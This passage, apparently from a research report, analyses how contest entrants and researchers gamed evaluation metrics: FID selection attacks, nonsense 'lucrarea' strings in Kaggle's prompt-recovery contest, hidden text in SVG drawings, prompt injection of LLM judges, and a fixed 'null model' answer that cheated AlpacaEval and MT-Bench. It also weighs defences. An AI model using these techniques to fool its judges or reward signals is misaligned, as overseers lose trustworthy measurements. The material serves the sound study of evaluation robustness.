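The honest dog entries may still have memorised some photographs. Stein and colleagues found exact copies in the output of most of the CIFAR10 generators they checked, but no conclusive evidence of exact copying on three collections of larger pictures. They note that memorisation mostly happens when the training set is small or contains duplicates, and 20,579 photographs is a small set by current standards. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022)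 shows that developers can reduce memorisation by leaving generated pictures that are too close to a training example out of the generator's updates. This suggests that a generator can learn what dogs look like without matching individual photographs so closely.

The ranking was also unstable for honest entries. The average shift between the public and private rankings was 94.7 places, more than half the roughly 167 places expected from randomly reshuffling 500 entries. Bai and colleagues attribute the shift to the change of network, but the reference photographs changed at the same time, and the contest results cannot separate the two effects. In either case, a small lead in FID is weak evidence of which model is better. Bai and colleagues point out that researchers commonly claim a new record on an improvement of less than 5%.

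### Improving FID without copying

MiFID only penalises pictures that are close to the training photographs, and later research found ways to improve FID without copying. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) traced the problem to Inception's training, which taught it to sort pictures into ImageNet's categories. FID uses the layer just before Inception picks a category. ImageNet has no category for human faces, so in pictures of people FID is most sensitive to objects such as bow ties and seat belts. A generator can therefore improve its score by matching how often these objects appear in real photographs.

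Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested how far they could lower FID by selecting pictures, without changing the generator or any individual picture. They generated 250,000 pictures with an ordinary GAN, gave each one a weight, and adjusted the weights to make FID as low as possible. They then drew 50,000 pictures using the weights as probabilities. To check whether the selected pictures were really better, they recalculated the Fréchet distance with ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, and with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

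| Pictures | Fall in FID (Inception) | Fall with ResNet-50 | Fall with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 66% | 37% | 4% |
| Places | 72% | 39% | 11% |
| Dogs | 42% | 17% | 5% |

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues write that a 60% improvement would normally count as a major breakthrough and should be obvious to anyone looking at the pictures. However, they saw no clear difference between pictures with high and low weights. The small change with CLIP also suggests little visible improvement.

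An entrant in the dog contest could have tried this method, since Inception was publicly available, but Bai and colleagues do not report that anyone did. NASNet would probably have been a weak safeguard because it was also an ImageNet classifier, and the ResNet-50 results suggest that pictures selected to score well on one such classifier also score better on another.

FID can also mislead when nobody is trying to exploit it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared StyleGAN2 with a GAN whose discriminator used a network pretrained on ImageNet. The two had similar FIDs, but the second produced many more distorted faces. They suspect that the discriminator's ImageNet training led the generator to reproduce the features that Inception detects. They still consider FID dependable for tracking a single training run, and generally reliable for small changes to one model.

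Stein and colleagues compared metrics with human judgement on a larger scale. They showed more than 1,000 paid participants pictures from 41 generators, mixed with real photographs, and asked which were real. Diffusion models, which create a picture by gradually removing noise, fooled people most often on three of the four collections, yet GANs often had better FIDs. Most of the disagreement between FID and human judgement disappeared when Stein and colleagues kept the Fréchet formula but replaced Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on a large and varied collection of pictures without category labels.

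By 2026, researchers could also train generators directly on FID. This had been impractical because a reliable FID needs about 50,000 pictures, far too many for a single training step. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) got around this by keeping running averages of the statistics while updating the generator on about 1,000 pictures at a time. Their best FID on ImageNet was 0.72, better than the 1.68 scored by real photographs outside the reference set. In a preference study, however, people chose real photographs more often than the output of the strongest generator tested, which had an FID of 0.77.

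In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) left a generator unchanged and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to all its pictures. The pattern was plainly visible and made the pictures worse, but FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56. They call this kind of failure "Fréchet hacking" and also found it during ordinary training on FID. Over one stretch of that training, the Fréchet distance measured with Inception fell by 29.4% while the distance measured with CLIP rose by 8.5%.

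### Which image metrics are in use in 2026?

FID remains the standard despite these problems. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) calls it the most popular metric and observes that researchers often use it without examining its limitations. *CADMA* (November 2026) describes it as the dominant benchmark for image generation, but notes that a better FID does not show whether the images have become more realistic or more varied, because the formula combines the two.

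Researchers now often report other metrics alongside the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) and *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) both add precision, recall and the DINOv2 version of the distance. Precision is roughly the share of generated pictures that fall close to real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall close to generated ones. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) also lists KID and CMMD, which compare two collections without assuming that their embeddings follow a bell curve. For pictures generated from text, *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) lists measures such as CLIPScore and ImageReward, which assess how well a picture fits the text or how people would rate it.

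Yang and colleagues propose a score averaged over six networks. For each network, they divide the generator's distance from the ImageNet training set by the distance of unseen real photographs from that set, so those photographs always score 1. Their best generator scores 1.89, which fits the preference study much better than its FID does. A trick that works on one network's embeddings should also gain less, because the other five networks count equally.

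These changes do little about copying. Yang and colleagues use the training set as the reference, so returning the training set would score 0 and beat the unseen real photographs. Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues argue in *GPIC* (2026) that a comparison with training data can fail to detect memorisation. Their new benchmark instead compares generated pictures with a million test photographs kept out of training. But their results suggest that a separate test set is not enough either. On the DINOv2 distance, their example generator scores 76.25 and a set of 50,000 real photographs scores 7.44. An entrant who submitted 50,000 training photographs would presumably also score close to 7.44. Real photographs also get precision and recall of about 0.95, so those measures would not expose the copies.

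To limit another kind of gaming, Chandrasegaran and colleagues strongly discourage developers from training on DINOv2 embeddings or on the benchmark's own distance, and require anyone who does so to disclose it. To detect copying, Stein and colleagues recommend searching the output directly for training pictures, using a calibrated pixel-by-pixel distance, and publishing the share of copies alongside the quality score. They acknowledge that this is labour-intensive and that the distance needs tuning.

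## How did nonsense text raise scores for guessed prompts?

In Kaggle's LLM Prompt Recovery contest, which closed in April 2024, each item had its own reference answer, so entrants could not win by copying a training set. But many found that a single text, sometimes meaningless, scored well against almost every reference.

Entrants saw a passage and a version of it that Gemma, one of Google's open language models, had rewritten. They had to guess the instruction Gemma had received, such as a request to turn the passage into a sea shanty. Teams submitted code, which had nine hours to process about 1,300 hidden items. One entrant's notes, *Business Understanding*, describe this format.

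Kaggle used a network called sentence-t5-base to convert each guess and the true instruction into embeddings. It then cubed their cosine similarity and averaged the results over all items. *LLM Prompt Recovery (PV:0.67)银牌方案总结(1)* (Roschild.Rui, 2024), a silver medallist's account, quotes the organisers as saying that they cubed the similarity to "attenuate the generous score given by embedding vectors for incorrect answers".

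The scores remained generous after cubing. Yüksel, in *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces*, calculated what various guesses would earn if the true instruction were "Convert this text into a sea shanty":

| Guess | Score |
|---|---|
| Transform this text into a sea shanty. | 0.97 |
| Convert this text into a shanty. | 0.90 |
| Convert this text into a song. | 0.64 |
| Make this text better. | 0.62 |
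| Convert this text into song lyrics. | 0.61 |
| Convert this text into rap format. | 0.59 |

"Make this text better" identifies nothing about the rewriting, yet it beats "song lyrics", which is nearly right.

### One sentence for every item

Entrants used the term "mean prompt" for a single guess that they submitted for every item. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, x is the embedding of the mean prompt, and t₁ to t_N are those of the hidden instructions. The score is then

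S(x) = (1/N) Σ (x · t_i)³.

Without the cube, this would equal x · m, where m is the average of the hidden embeddings, so the best x would point in the same direction as m. Cubing shifts the best x somewhat, but a sentence whose embedding points in nearly the same direction as m still scores well. Vague requests to improve a text tend to have such embeddings.

"Improve the text to this" scored 0.60 on the public leaderboard. The same entrant reported in *Iteration 7. Pause and analysis* (2024) that many submissions using Mixtral, a large language model, scored lower. The best-known mean prompt scored 0.63. It began "Please improve this text using the writing style" and then asked for the same meaning in a different tone. In the final standings on CLIST's *Standings LLM Prompt Recovery*, the team in 468th place out of more than 2,000 also scored 0.63.

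A model that read both passages could score lower than a fixed sentence partly because the task was ambiguous. In *Solution Summary*, the same entrant points out that a general request for different words and a specific request to replace "beautiful" with "cute" could produce the same rewrite. A model that guesses the specific request when the true one was general loses points, even though its guess also explains the text.

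### What cubing changed

*Iteration 7. Pause and analysis* notes that cubing the similarities favors entries with more variable results. For the same average similarity, a more variable entry scores higher. An entry with similarities of 0.8 and 0.8 averages 0.512 after cubing, while one with 0.6 and 1.0 averages 0.608, although both average 0.8 before cubing. Cubing cannot change which of two guesses scores higher on a particular item, because a larger similarity always has a larger cube.

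Cubing should have favoured specific guesses over the mean prompt. As an invented example, suppose a generic sentence has a similarity of 0.85 on every item, while a specific guess has 0.98 when it is right and 0.78 when it is wrong. Without cubing, specific guesses score better on average if they are right more than 35% of the time. With cubing, the threshold falls to 30%. The organisers' adjustment therefore helped teams that attempted the task, but not enough to make up for poor guesses.

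### Adding generic text to a model's guesses

Teams could combine the two approaches. The entrant who had used Mixtral added "Improve the text to this" to Mixtral's guesses, and the score rose from 0.61 to 0.63. The same person later joined the guesses of four fine-tuned models end to end, which scored 0.64 on the public leaderboard and 0.65 on the private one. Adding the 0.63 mean prompt raised these scores to 0.66 and 0.67. Roschild.Rui's team also reached 0.66 and 0.67, by joining guesses from three models and adding a generic phrase to one of them.

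payanotty (2024), in *LLM_Prompt_Recovery*, suggests an explanation. The scoring network averages the vectors of all the tokens in a text (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes), so joining two guesses has roughly the effect of averaging their embeddings. If both guesses have a similarity of 0.8 to the truth but are wrong in unrelated ways, averaging keeps what they share and partly cancels their errors. The similarity of the average is 0.8/√0.82, or about 0.88, which raises the cubed score from 0.51 to 0.69. Roschild.Rui compared the three models' guesses on 30 examples and saw clear differences between them, which fits this explanation.

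Averaging several models' predictions is a standard and legitimate technique in forecasting. Here it produced a string of separate instructions, which would be no more useful than the best one alone to a person trying to recover the prompt. The metric was also sensitive to trivial details. Roschild.Rui gained about 0.01 by removing the final full stop from one model's guesses. *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition*, an entrant's short announcement, describes adding generic prompts as a way "to game the metric".

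### Working out the hidden instructions from scores

To improve a mean prompt, teams needed to know what the hidden instructions were like, but the organisers had released only one example. Many teams created practice data by having one language model invent instructions and Gemma carry them out. Scores on these data did not predict leaderboard scores well. The *Iteration 7* entrant scored 0.81 on instructions that GPT-4 had reconstructed, but stayed close to 0.6 on the leaderboard.

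Mean prompts provided better information, because when a team submits the same guess for every item, its score depends only on that guess and the hidden instructions. If Kaggle had reported exact scores without cubing the similarities, each score would have given one linear equation for the average embedding m. The embeddings have 768 numbers, so 768 suitable submissions would have revealed m. Teams had rounded, cubed scores and far fewer submissions, so they used the scores to select practice data instead.

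payanotty describes how the team in 12th place built a validation set on which between 40 and 90 mean prompts scored much as they had on the leaderboard. ktm (2024), in *LLM Prompt Recoveryコンペの振り返り*, did something similar, keeping a set of invented instructions only if its scores for known mean prompts had a correlation above 0.80 with their leaderboard scores. The team behind *Prompt Recovery Challenge* generated about 10,000 near-random sentences a minute and discarded 99.5% of them because they did not fit the known scores.

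ktm also used submissions to learn about the hidden texts themselves. They showed that the word "Verse" appeared in 7–9% of Gemma's rewritings, so ktm added "song" to the guess whenever it appeared.

### Searching for token strings

Once a team had a realistic collection of instructions, it could use a computer to search for the text closest to all of them, whether or not that text made sense. Yüksel's program filled ten positions from left to right, trying every token in the network's vocabulary at each position and keeping the one with the highest average score. It then went through the positions again. The result was "Text this PieceICWLISHTION aslucrarea", which scored higher on average than any natural sentence Yüksel had tried.

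The *Prompt Recovery Challenge* team instead made about 600 random variations of each promising string, kept the best few and repeated the process. The strings grew to 50 or 60 words before improvement levelled off. The team then pruned them and resumed the search.

The seventh-place entrant started by testing changes on the leaderboard. According to *[Day 12]🧟成為特級LLM咒言師的第一天* (2024), a Taiwanese blog post that reconstructs the method, the entrant inserted, deleted or replaced a token in "Improve this text", submitted the result and kept the change if the score rose. The final string includes "articleify somehow complete seamless fresh succinpth tone".

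By 3 April, some teams had climbed steadily to 0.70, and the *Iteration 7* entrant could not work out how. The explanation came after the deadline. payanotty's slides quote the winning team's advice to append a string ending in several repetitions of "lucrarea", a Romanian word for a piece of work. The winners put the gain at up to 0.05. ktm lists the top five teams and the tenth-placed team as having used the word.

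The trick relied on an invisible marker that the scoring network adds to the end of every text it processes. payanotty explains that adding several more of these markers to a guess raised its similarity to the hidden instruction in the PyTorch version of the software. This probably worked because every hidden instruction also ends with the marker, so extra copies move the guess towards something all the instructions share.

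Kaggle, however, calculated the scores with a TensorFlow version, which treated a typed end marker as ordinary characters. According to payanotty, the winners therefore searched exhaustively for ordinary text whose embedding was close to the marker's, and found "lucrarea". ktm gives a slightly different account, in which TensorFlow split the typed marker into four fragments and "lucrarea" was the token closest to them, for reasons ktm does not know. Yüksel's program excluded special markers and looked for high average scores, but the string it found also ended in "lucrarea". This supports the claim that the word is close to most instructions, though it does not show which account of the cause is right.

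The silver medallists announced a score of 0.657, which was 0.059 behind the top team, so the winners scored about 0.716. If the string added the full 0.05, the winners would have scored about 0.67 without it, the same as the ensembles that added only generic English. The gain was described as "up to" 0.05, so it may have been smaller on their final entry, in which case the rest of their method contributed more. Either way, the string probably raised them many places, since 0.05 is more than the gap between first place and those ensembles.

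### How much prompt recovery was left?

The *Prompt Recovery Challenge* team finished 13th out of 2,175 by submitting the same optimised string for every item. It did not use the texts, so it recovered no prompts. The team had been 12th on the public leaderboard, which applied the same formula to a random share of the items.

The team had also tried to use the texts. It sorted its practice instructions into 13 groups and found a separate string for each. These strings scored 1–8% better within their own group and 1–8% worse outside it. The team's program could identify the hidden instruction's group about 40% of the time, compared with 7% by chance, but the team estimated that it needed 60% for a worthwhile gain.

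ktm's entry shows more precisely what real recovery was worth. A search for a better mean prompt, which kept to English words, produced a clumsy sentence that scored 0.66 on its own. ktm then added details inferred from each pair of texts:

| What ktm inferred | Gain in public score |
|---|---|
| Kind of text, such as an email or speech | 0.003–0.005 |
| Change of tone, such as "more casual" | about 0.01 |
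| Topic, from simple rules | about 0.005 |
| Words in the rewriting that probably came from the instruction | 0.01–0.02 |

If these gains add up, they total between 0.03 and 0.04. They reflect real progress on the task, but together they were smaller than the largest gain the winners got from their nonsense string. The tone prediction raised the score about as much as deleting a full stop did for Roschild.Rui.

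The seventh-place entry also combined the two kinds of work. It took guesses from two language models and measured their agreement, a, as the cubed similarity between the guesses. It then aimed for a point in embedding space that gave the guesses a combined weight of 0.2 + 0.4a² and the mean prompt the rest. At an agreement of 0.7, the guesses had about 40% of the weight, and even at perfect agreement, the mean prompt kept 40%. This was a sensible response to unreliable guesses, and it let the entry rely most on recovery where recovery was most likely to have worked.

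The instructions may still have been possible to recover. In the *Iteration 7* entrant's tests, GPT-4 paraphrases that kept an instruction's meaning always scored above 0.70, so an entry that correctly paraphrased every hidden instruction would probably have matched or beaten the winners. The leading scores therefore leave a lot of room for better recovery, but it is hard to tell from them how well the leading teams' models could recover instructions.

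### Would another metric have worked better?

The organisers had expected embeddings to give wrong answers scores that were too high, so they cubed the scores. ktm's July 2024 slides still show the "lucrarea" teams in the top places, so Kaggle evidently let those results stand. payanotty called the winning method a kind of metric hack but found it instructive.

*Solution Summary* is more critical and describes similarity as probably a poor choice. It suggests scoring a guess by perplexity instead, which would measure how well the guessed instruction predicts Gemma's rewriting. Different instructions that lead to the same text could then all score well, and a generic sentence should score badly whenever the rewriting is distinctive. But running a language model on every guess would have taken Kaggle much more compute than comparing embeddings.

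Yüksel proposes keeping the similarity score and adding a classifier that checks whether a guess is valid English. This would probably have stopped the "lucrarea" strings, but not the mean prompt, which scored 0.63, and perhaps not ktm's, which scored 0.66. Yüksel expects entrants to look for strings that fool the classifier, and thinks a larger embedding network would make such strings harder to find but would not eliminate them.

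Exact matching would give no credit to nonsense or to several guesses joined together. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reports exact recovery rates for the related task of reconstructing a hidden prompt from the probabilities a model assigns to its next words. Yüksel considers exact matching too harsh for the Kaggle contest because the same instruction can be phrased in many valid ways.

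## What do entrants do when an AI model is the judge?

An organiser who finds similarity scores too crude can have a larger AI model examine each entry. Kaggle did this in its 2025 contest Drawing with LLMs, where entrants wrote programs that turned a short description into a drawing. The drawings had to be in SVG, a format that stores a picture as code for shapes and colours instead of as pixels. *Text-to-SVG Genie*, Harsh-BH's project for the contest, aims to build specialised programs that write SVG code better than general-purpose language models do.

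According to Ansah's *Natural Language to SVG Generation by Enforcing Constraints through Reinforcement Learning*, a drawing could take up at most 10,000 bytes, could use only approved elements, and could not include pixel images or outside data. Each program had five minutes per drawing and nine hours overall.

### How the contest scored a drawing

*Drawing with LLM*, Xiong's demonstration project that uses the contest's example descriptions, includes a copy of the scoring code. The code converts the drawing into an ordinary picture and has PaliGemma 2, an open Google model, answer multiple-choice questions about it. For a red circle, the questions might be whether the picture contains a red circle and which of four shapes is present. The code uses only the probabilities that PaliGemma assigns to the listed options, and the score for each question is the probability of the right one.

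A second model rates how attractive the picture is, without using the description. CLIP turns the picture into an embedding, a small network converts the embedding into an aesthetic rating, and the code divides that rating by 10.

Finally, the code has PaliGemma transcribe any writing in the picture, because an entrant could otherwise just write the answers there. The first four characters are free, and each further character multiplies the score by about 0.37. If q is the average probability of the right answers, a is the aesthetic score and n is the number of characters, the full formula is

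score = 1.25qa / (0.25q + a) × min(1, e^(4−n)).

The first part is a weighted harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower of two numbers than an ordinary average does. Here q has four times the weight of a. Suppose PaliGemma gives the right answers to two questions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, so q is 0.8. If the aesthetic score is 0.5 and the picture has no writing, the score is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. The table shows how an entrant could change it:

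| Version of the entry | q | a | Characters read | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Perfect answers | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Perfect aesthetic score | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Perfect answers, thanks to the caption "red circle" | 1.0 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.002 |

In this invented case, perfecting either part of the score brings the same gain. The aesthetic score has much less weight, but it starts lower, so it can rise further. A visible caption ruins the entry.

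The organisers also expected entrants to try to fool the networks with fine pixel patterns, which can change a network's output without being obvious to a person. Before the questions and the aesthetic rating, the code crops the picture slightly at a random position, compresses it twice and smooths it with three filters. A comment in the code describes these steps as "an ensemble of defenses". To check for writing, the code uses a separate copy that it only crops and compresses.

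### Four attacks in the top five

The fourth-placed entrant, clarkkev, in *SVG Diffusion*, claims to have been the only one in the top five who did not attack the metric:

| Place | Method, according to clarkkev | Part of the score it would raise |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | Hid text in the drawings | Probably the answers |
| 3rd and 5th | Directly optimised the aesthetic score | Aesthetic score |
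| 4th | Generated a picture, converted it into shapes and refined them | Both, through a better drawing |

The competitor who wrote this account comes off well in it, but the scoring code makes both kinds of attack plausible. Each program received the description but not the questions. If it wrote key words from the description into the picture, PaliGemma could use them to answer many of the questions. The words also had to stay out of PaliGemma's transcription of the picture. This was possible because PaliGemma used a different prompt and a differently processed copy of the picture for each task, so a word could influence the answers without appearing in the transcription.

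The aesthetic score was easier to target. Anyone could download CLIP and the rating network, so entrants could repeatedly adjust a drawing on their own computers to raise its rating. Since the description didn't affect the rating, a decoration that worked on one drawing might work on many, much as one generic sentence had scored well against most of the hidden prompts. The code also doesn't cap the rating, although its notes describe a scale from 0 to 1.

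clarkkev's program began with a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, which made an ordinary picture from the description. The program converted this into rough shapes and refined them with diffvg, a tool that calculates how a small change to a shape would alter the finished picture. This was real work on the drawing task, and it beat one of the two aesthetic attacks. But it relied on an image generator and a conversion program, so even this entry says little about how well language models can write drawing code.

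A person comparing the drawings would give no credit for text too faint to notice. Another vision model might be a poor check because it could read the same hidden words. A second judge could expose this trick only if writing in the drawings didn't influence its answers to the questions.

### Is training on the score an attack?

clarkkev trained the image generator with DRaFT, a method that adjusts a generator so that its pictures earn a higher reward from a scoring program. The stated purpose was to produce high-quality pictures in a style that suits SVG. An entrant who used the contest's own models as the reward would be optimising the same numbers as the third- and fifth-placed teams.

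Hiding a word in a finished drawing raises the score without improving the drawing. Training the generator on the score changes how it draws across many descriptions, and can raise the score by making the right objects appear in the right colours. But the generator can also learn to exploit flaws in the reward, because nothing in the procedure favours real improvements over tricks. Whether training on the score amounts to gaming therefore depends on what the generator learns. Flaws in the reward can also be exploited without training, when one language model keeps revising an essay according to another model's feedback.

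A generator trained on rewards sometimes learns the intended task. *Flow-GRPO* applies reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and learns from their rewards, to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the generator clarkkev started from. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% on a test of object counts, colours and positions, and from 59% to 92% on drawing written words. Image quality and variety did not fall noticeably. By contrast, generators trained directly on FID sometimes learned to exploit it.

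Ansah's project shows how much depends on the reward. It trained Qwen 2.5 Coder, a language model for programming, to write SVG code for the contest. The first stage used example drawings, and the second used reinforcement learning with these rewards:

| What the program checked | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Labels marking the reasoning and the answer | 1.0 |
| The labels in the right order | 0.5 |
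| File size | 0.5 |
| SVG code with a proper beginning and end | 1.0 |
| Similarity between the picture and the description | 1.0 |

If the program adds these up, a blank drawing in the right format earns three of the four available points. The training method, GRPO, reduces this problem by comparing several outputs for the same description and reinforcing the better ones. Once they all have the right format, their scores differ only in similarity. Ansah reports that early in training, the model occasionally found ways to earn reward without improving its drawings. By the end, nearly all its output satisfied the contest's constraints in Ansah's own tests.

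Ansah measured similarity with BLIP, which was not one of the contest's scoring models. A gain in the contest score would have been some evidence of better drawings, because a trick that raised BLIP's similarity score might not work on PaliGemma or CLIP. An entrant who trains on the contest's own models needs another judge, kept out of training, to make that check.

### When fooling the judges was the task

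In another Kaggle contest, LLMs: You Can't Please Them All (2024–2025), entrants wrote short essays for several language models to grade, and an entry scored well if the models disagreed. The goal was to attack the judges, so entrants who manipulated them weren't gaming the contest.

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) examined the leading entries and found that nearly all the effective ones included a direct instruction to give a particular score. Many used unusual formatting to separate the instruction from the essay, and some made it look like a message from someone in authority. This technique, known as prompt injection, works because a language model receives the organiser's instructions and the entry as one stretch of text, and can mistake part of the entry for an instruction. Some judges were more vulnerable than others. An instruction that one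 judge followed and another ignored was ideal for this contest because it produced a large disagreement between them.

The winning entry also began with a long string of rare words. Maloyan and Namiot suggest that these overwhelmed the judges and made them more likely to obey the instruction that followed. Their own experiments point the other way. They tried four kinds of attack on several models, using four judging tasks with 50 examples each, and counted an attack as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or reversed a verdict. The success rates for two sizes of Gemma 3 were:

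| Attack | 27 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 57.5% | 66.7% |
| Rare words, then the instruction | 48.7% | 55.5% |
| Relevant text, a break in the format, then the instruction | 67.7% | 67.4% |
| Wording found by automated search | 72.3% | 73.8% |

Adding rare words reduced the success rate on both models. The reported margins of error, about four or five points, look too small for 200 yes-or-no results, where roughly seven would be normal. But because the rate fell on both models, the rare words probably didn't help against these judges. They may still have helped in the contest, where the judges could have been different models and the aim was to make them disagree.

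Maloyan and Namiot also conclude that smaller models are more vulnerable. On average, the four attacks succeeded 65.9% of the time against the smaller Gemma model and 61.6% against the larger one, so a larger judge from the same family would have been only slightly safer.

### A fixed answer that beat real chatbots

Chatbot developers have also competed on automatic benchmarks, where a language model judges the answers instead of human voters. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested how high a model could score on these without answering any questions. Their "null model" returned the same text whatever the user asked, which people would have rejected every time.

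The researchers tried it on three benchmarks, all with a November 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto compare each answer with one from a reference model, while MT-Bench scores each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers assumed that a cheater could query the judge but not see the benchmark's questions.

Answers that contained self-praise or told the judge to choose them won less than 1% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval. The successful entry imitated the layout that the benchmark used to present answers to the judge, GPT-4. GPT-4 failed to detect where the entry ended and compared two fake, empty answers inside it. When two answers were equally good, GPT-4 tended to prefer the first, so the researchers arranged the fakes to exploit this. They also designed the entry to win if the benchmark reversed the order of the real answers.

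To improve the result, they added a string of text to the beginning of the entry and changed the string at random, keeping changes that made the judge more likely to choose the entry. For AlpacaEval, they did this for 384 steps using only ten publicly available questions. The string then worked on the benchmark's 805 questions, which they had not used in the search.

| Benchmark | Best verified model, October 2024 | Fixed answer | Fixed answer with the added string |
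|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted win rate | 51.3% | 59.5% | 76.9% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

The lead on Arena-Hard-Auto is within the margin of error, but on the other two benchmarks the fixed answer clearly beat every verified model. AlpacaEval's organisers had introduced the length adjustment because the judge favoured long answers and developers could exploit that. The fixed answer was short, so the adjustment raised its score by ten to seventeen points.

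These results date from 2024 and concern a judge from 2023, so they do not show how often the same text would fool a current model. They do show that a high correlation with human votes does not protect a benchmark against a deliberate attack. Automatic benchmarks had become popular partly because their rankings agreed closely with those from human voters, but that agreement was measured on models that answered the questions.

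### Which defences have researchers tested?

The drawing contest tested image filters and random crops as defenses in practice. If clarkkev's account is right, four of the top five entrants still found ways around the scoring system. The filters may have blocked cruder attacks, but entries that used attacks could still rank near the top.

Maloyan and Namiot tested four defences for judges that read text. One flags passages that a small language model finds unusually predictable or surprising. Another removes phrases that look like commands to the judge, and a third uses a classifier trained on 10,000 hostile and harmless prompts. The fourth uses a committee of three, five or seven models and takes their majority verdict or median score. They conclude that combining defences makes judges significantly more robust, and particularly recommend diverse committees and judges that compare entries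 instead of scoring them one at a time.

Comparison alone is not enough, since Zheng and colleagues got their fixed answer past the judge on two benchmarks that used comparison. A committee of judges can make matters worse. If an attack fools each of five judges independently 30% of the time, it will win a majority only 16% of the time. But if it fools each one 60% of the time, as attacks on Gemma typically did, it will win a majority 68% of the time. Adding judges therefore helps only if they usually resist the attack.

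Judges also tend to make the same mistakes. Maloyan and Namiot found that attacks developed on one model worked on others between 50.5% and 62.6% of the time. Correlated errors can greatly reduce the value of a panel, as the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests. A standard formula treats a panel of n judges as equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. By this formula, nine judges are equivalent to only two independent ones if the correlation is about 0.44.

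A panel of different judges is not necessarily reliable either. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that individual models were reasonably consistent when they labelled text as safe or unsafe, but disagreed substantially with one another. The models did not seem to share a definition of safety, so combining them could add variability instead of removing errors. According to the paper, simple agreement rates can also be misleading when one label is much more common. For example, if two judges each call 95% of texts safe at random, they will agree about 90% of the time without having assessed anything. The study covered safety labels, not contest entries, but a panel judging quality could have the same problem.

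How the organiser combines the judges' votes also matters. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a panel of 14 models that checked AI-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. The models accepted bad feedback too readily, so the researchers rejected any feedback that at least four of the 14 called invalid. This reduced the panel's largest error to 2.8%. A statistical correction based on about 200 hours of human labelling reduced it to 1.2%.

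AICET's judges faced ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate attacks, but a veto of this kind should also make attacks harder. An attack that fools each judge 60% of the time would have to fool at least 11 of the 14, which would happen about 12% of the time if the judges erred independently. It would succeed more often if their errors were correlated. The veto can also hurt honest entrants. If each judge independently rejected good work 10% of the time, the panel would reject about 4% of good entries.

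Organisers can also repair an evaluator while a contest is running. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) asked entrants to find attacks on language models and offered $5,000. Four days after it opened in March, the organisers began checking more strictly that the reported responses were reproducible and plausible for the model in question. They also stopped repeated attacks from inflating scores.

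## How could cell-simulation entries score higher without predicting better?

Arc Institute, a biomedical research institute, also had to repair its scoring while a contest was running. Its 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge asked entrants to predict how human cells respond when researchers turn down the activity of one gene. Laboratories measure this with an experiment called Perturb-seq. They suppress the gene with CRISPR interference, then count the RNA molecules each cell has made from each of about 18,000 genes, which shows how active each gene is.

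Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* explains that the organisers wanted to know whether a model could replace such an experiment. If so, researchers could screen thousands of possible changes by computer and test only the most promising in the laboratory.

Arc turned down 300 genes in H1, a line of human embryonic stem cells, and measured about 1,000 cells for each gene. Entrants received the results for 150 genes, according to BiopharmaTrend's *Arc Institute launches Virtual Cell Challenge* (2025). Another 50 genes, the validation set, determined the public leaderboard, and the remaining 100 determined the final ranking. Arc chose stem cells so that entrants could not look up the answers, since most large public datasets come from other kinds of cell. Entrants could still use data on the same genes from those other cells.

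Each entry was a table of every gene's activity in every simulated cell. Entrants also submitted their own control cells, with no gene turned down. The scoring software compared the two groups to calculate the changes each entry predicted.

### Three metrics and a floor

The perturbation discrimination score (PDS) measures whether an entry's predictions for different genes can be told apart. The software averages all the simulated cells for one suppressed gene and subtracts the average control cell, which leaves a list of predicted changes. It then compares this list with the real changes for every gene in the test. The distance it uses, called L1, is the sum of the absolute differences. If the correct gene is the kth closest of N, the score is

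PDS = 1 − (k − 1)/N.

An entry gets 1 if the correct gene is the closest and 0.9 if it is the sixth closest of 50. Guessing gives about 0.5.

For the differential expression score (DES), the software tests each gene for a statistical difference in activity between the perturbed cells and the controls. The DES is the share of the really changed genes that the entry also shows as changed. The software limits how many genes it counts from each entry to stop entrants from claiming that every gene changed. If 100 genes really changed and an entry shows 400 as changed, the software keeps the 100 with the largest fold changes (the ratios between a gene's average activity in the two groups). If 30 of those 100 really changed, the DES is 0.30.

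The third metric, mean absolute error (MAE), is the average difference between predicted and measured activity across all genes. Lower is better.

To combine the metrics, the software compared each one with a baseline that predicted the same thing for every gene, namely the average effect seen in the training data. lcmchris, in *A little foray into the virtual cell challenge*, gives the baseline's results as 0.106 for DES, 0.514 for PDS and 0.027 for MAE. With x for the entry's result and b for the baseline's, the rescaled scores were

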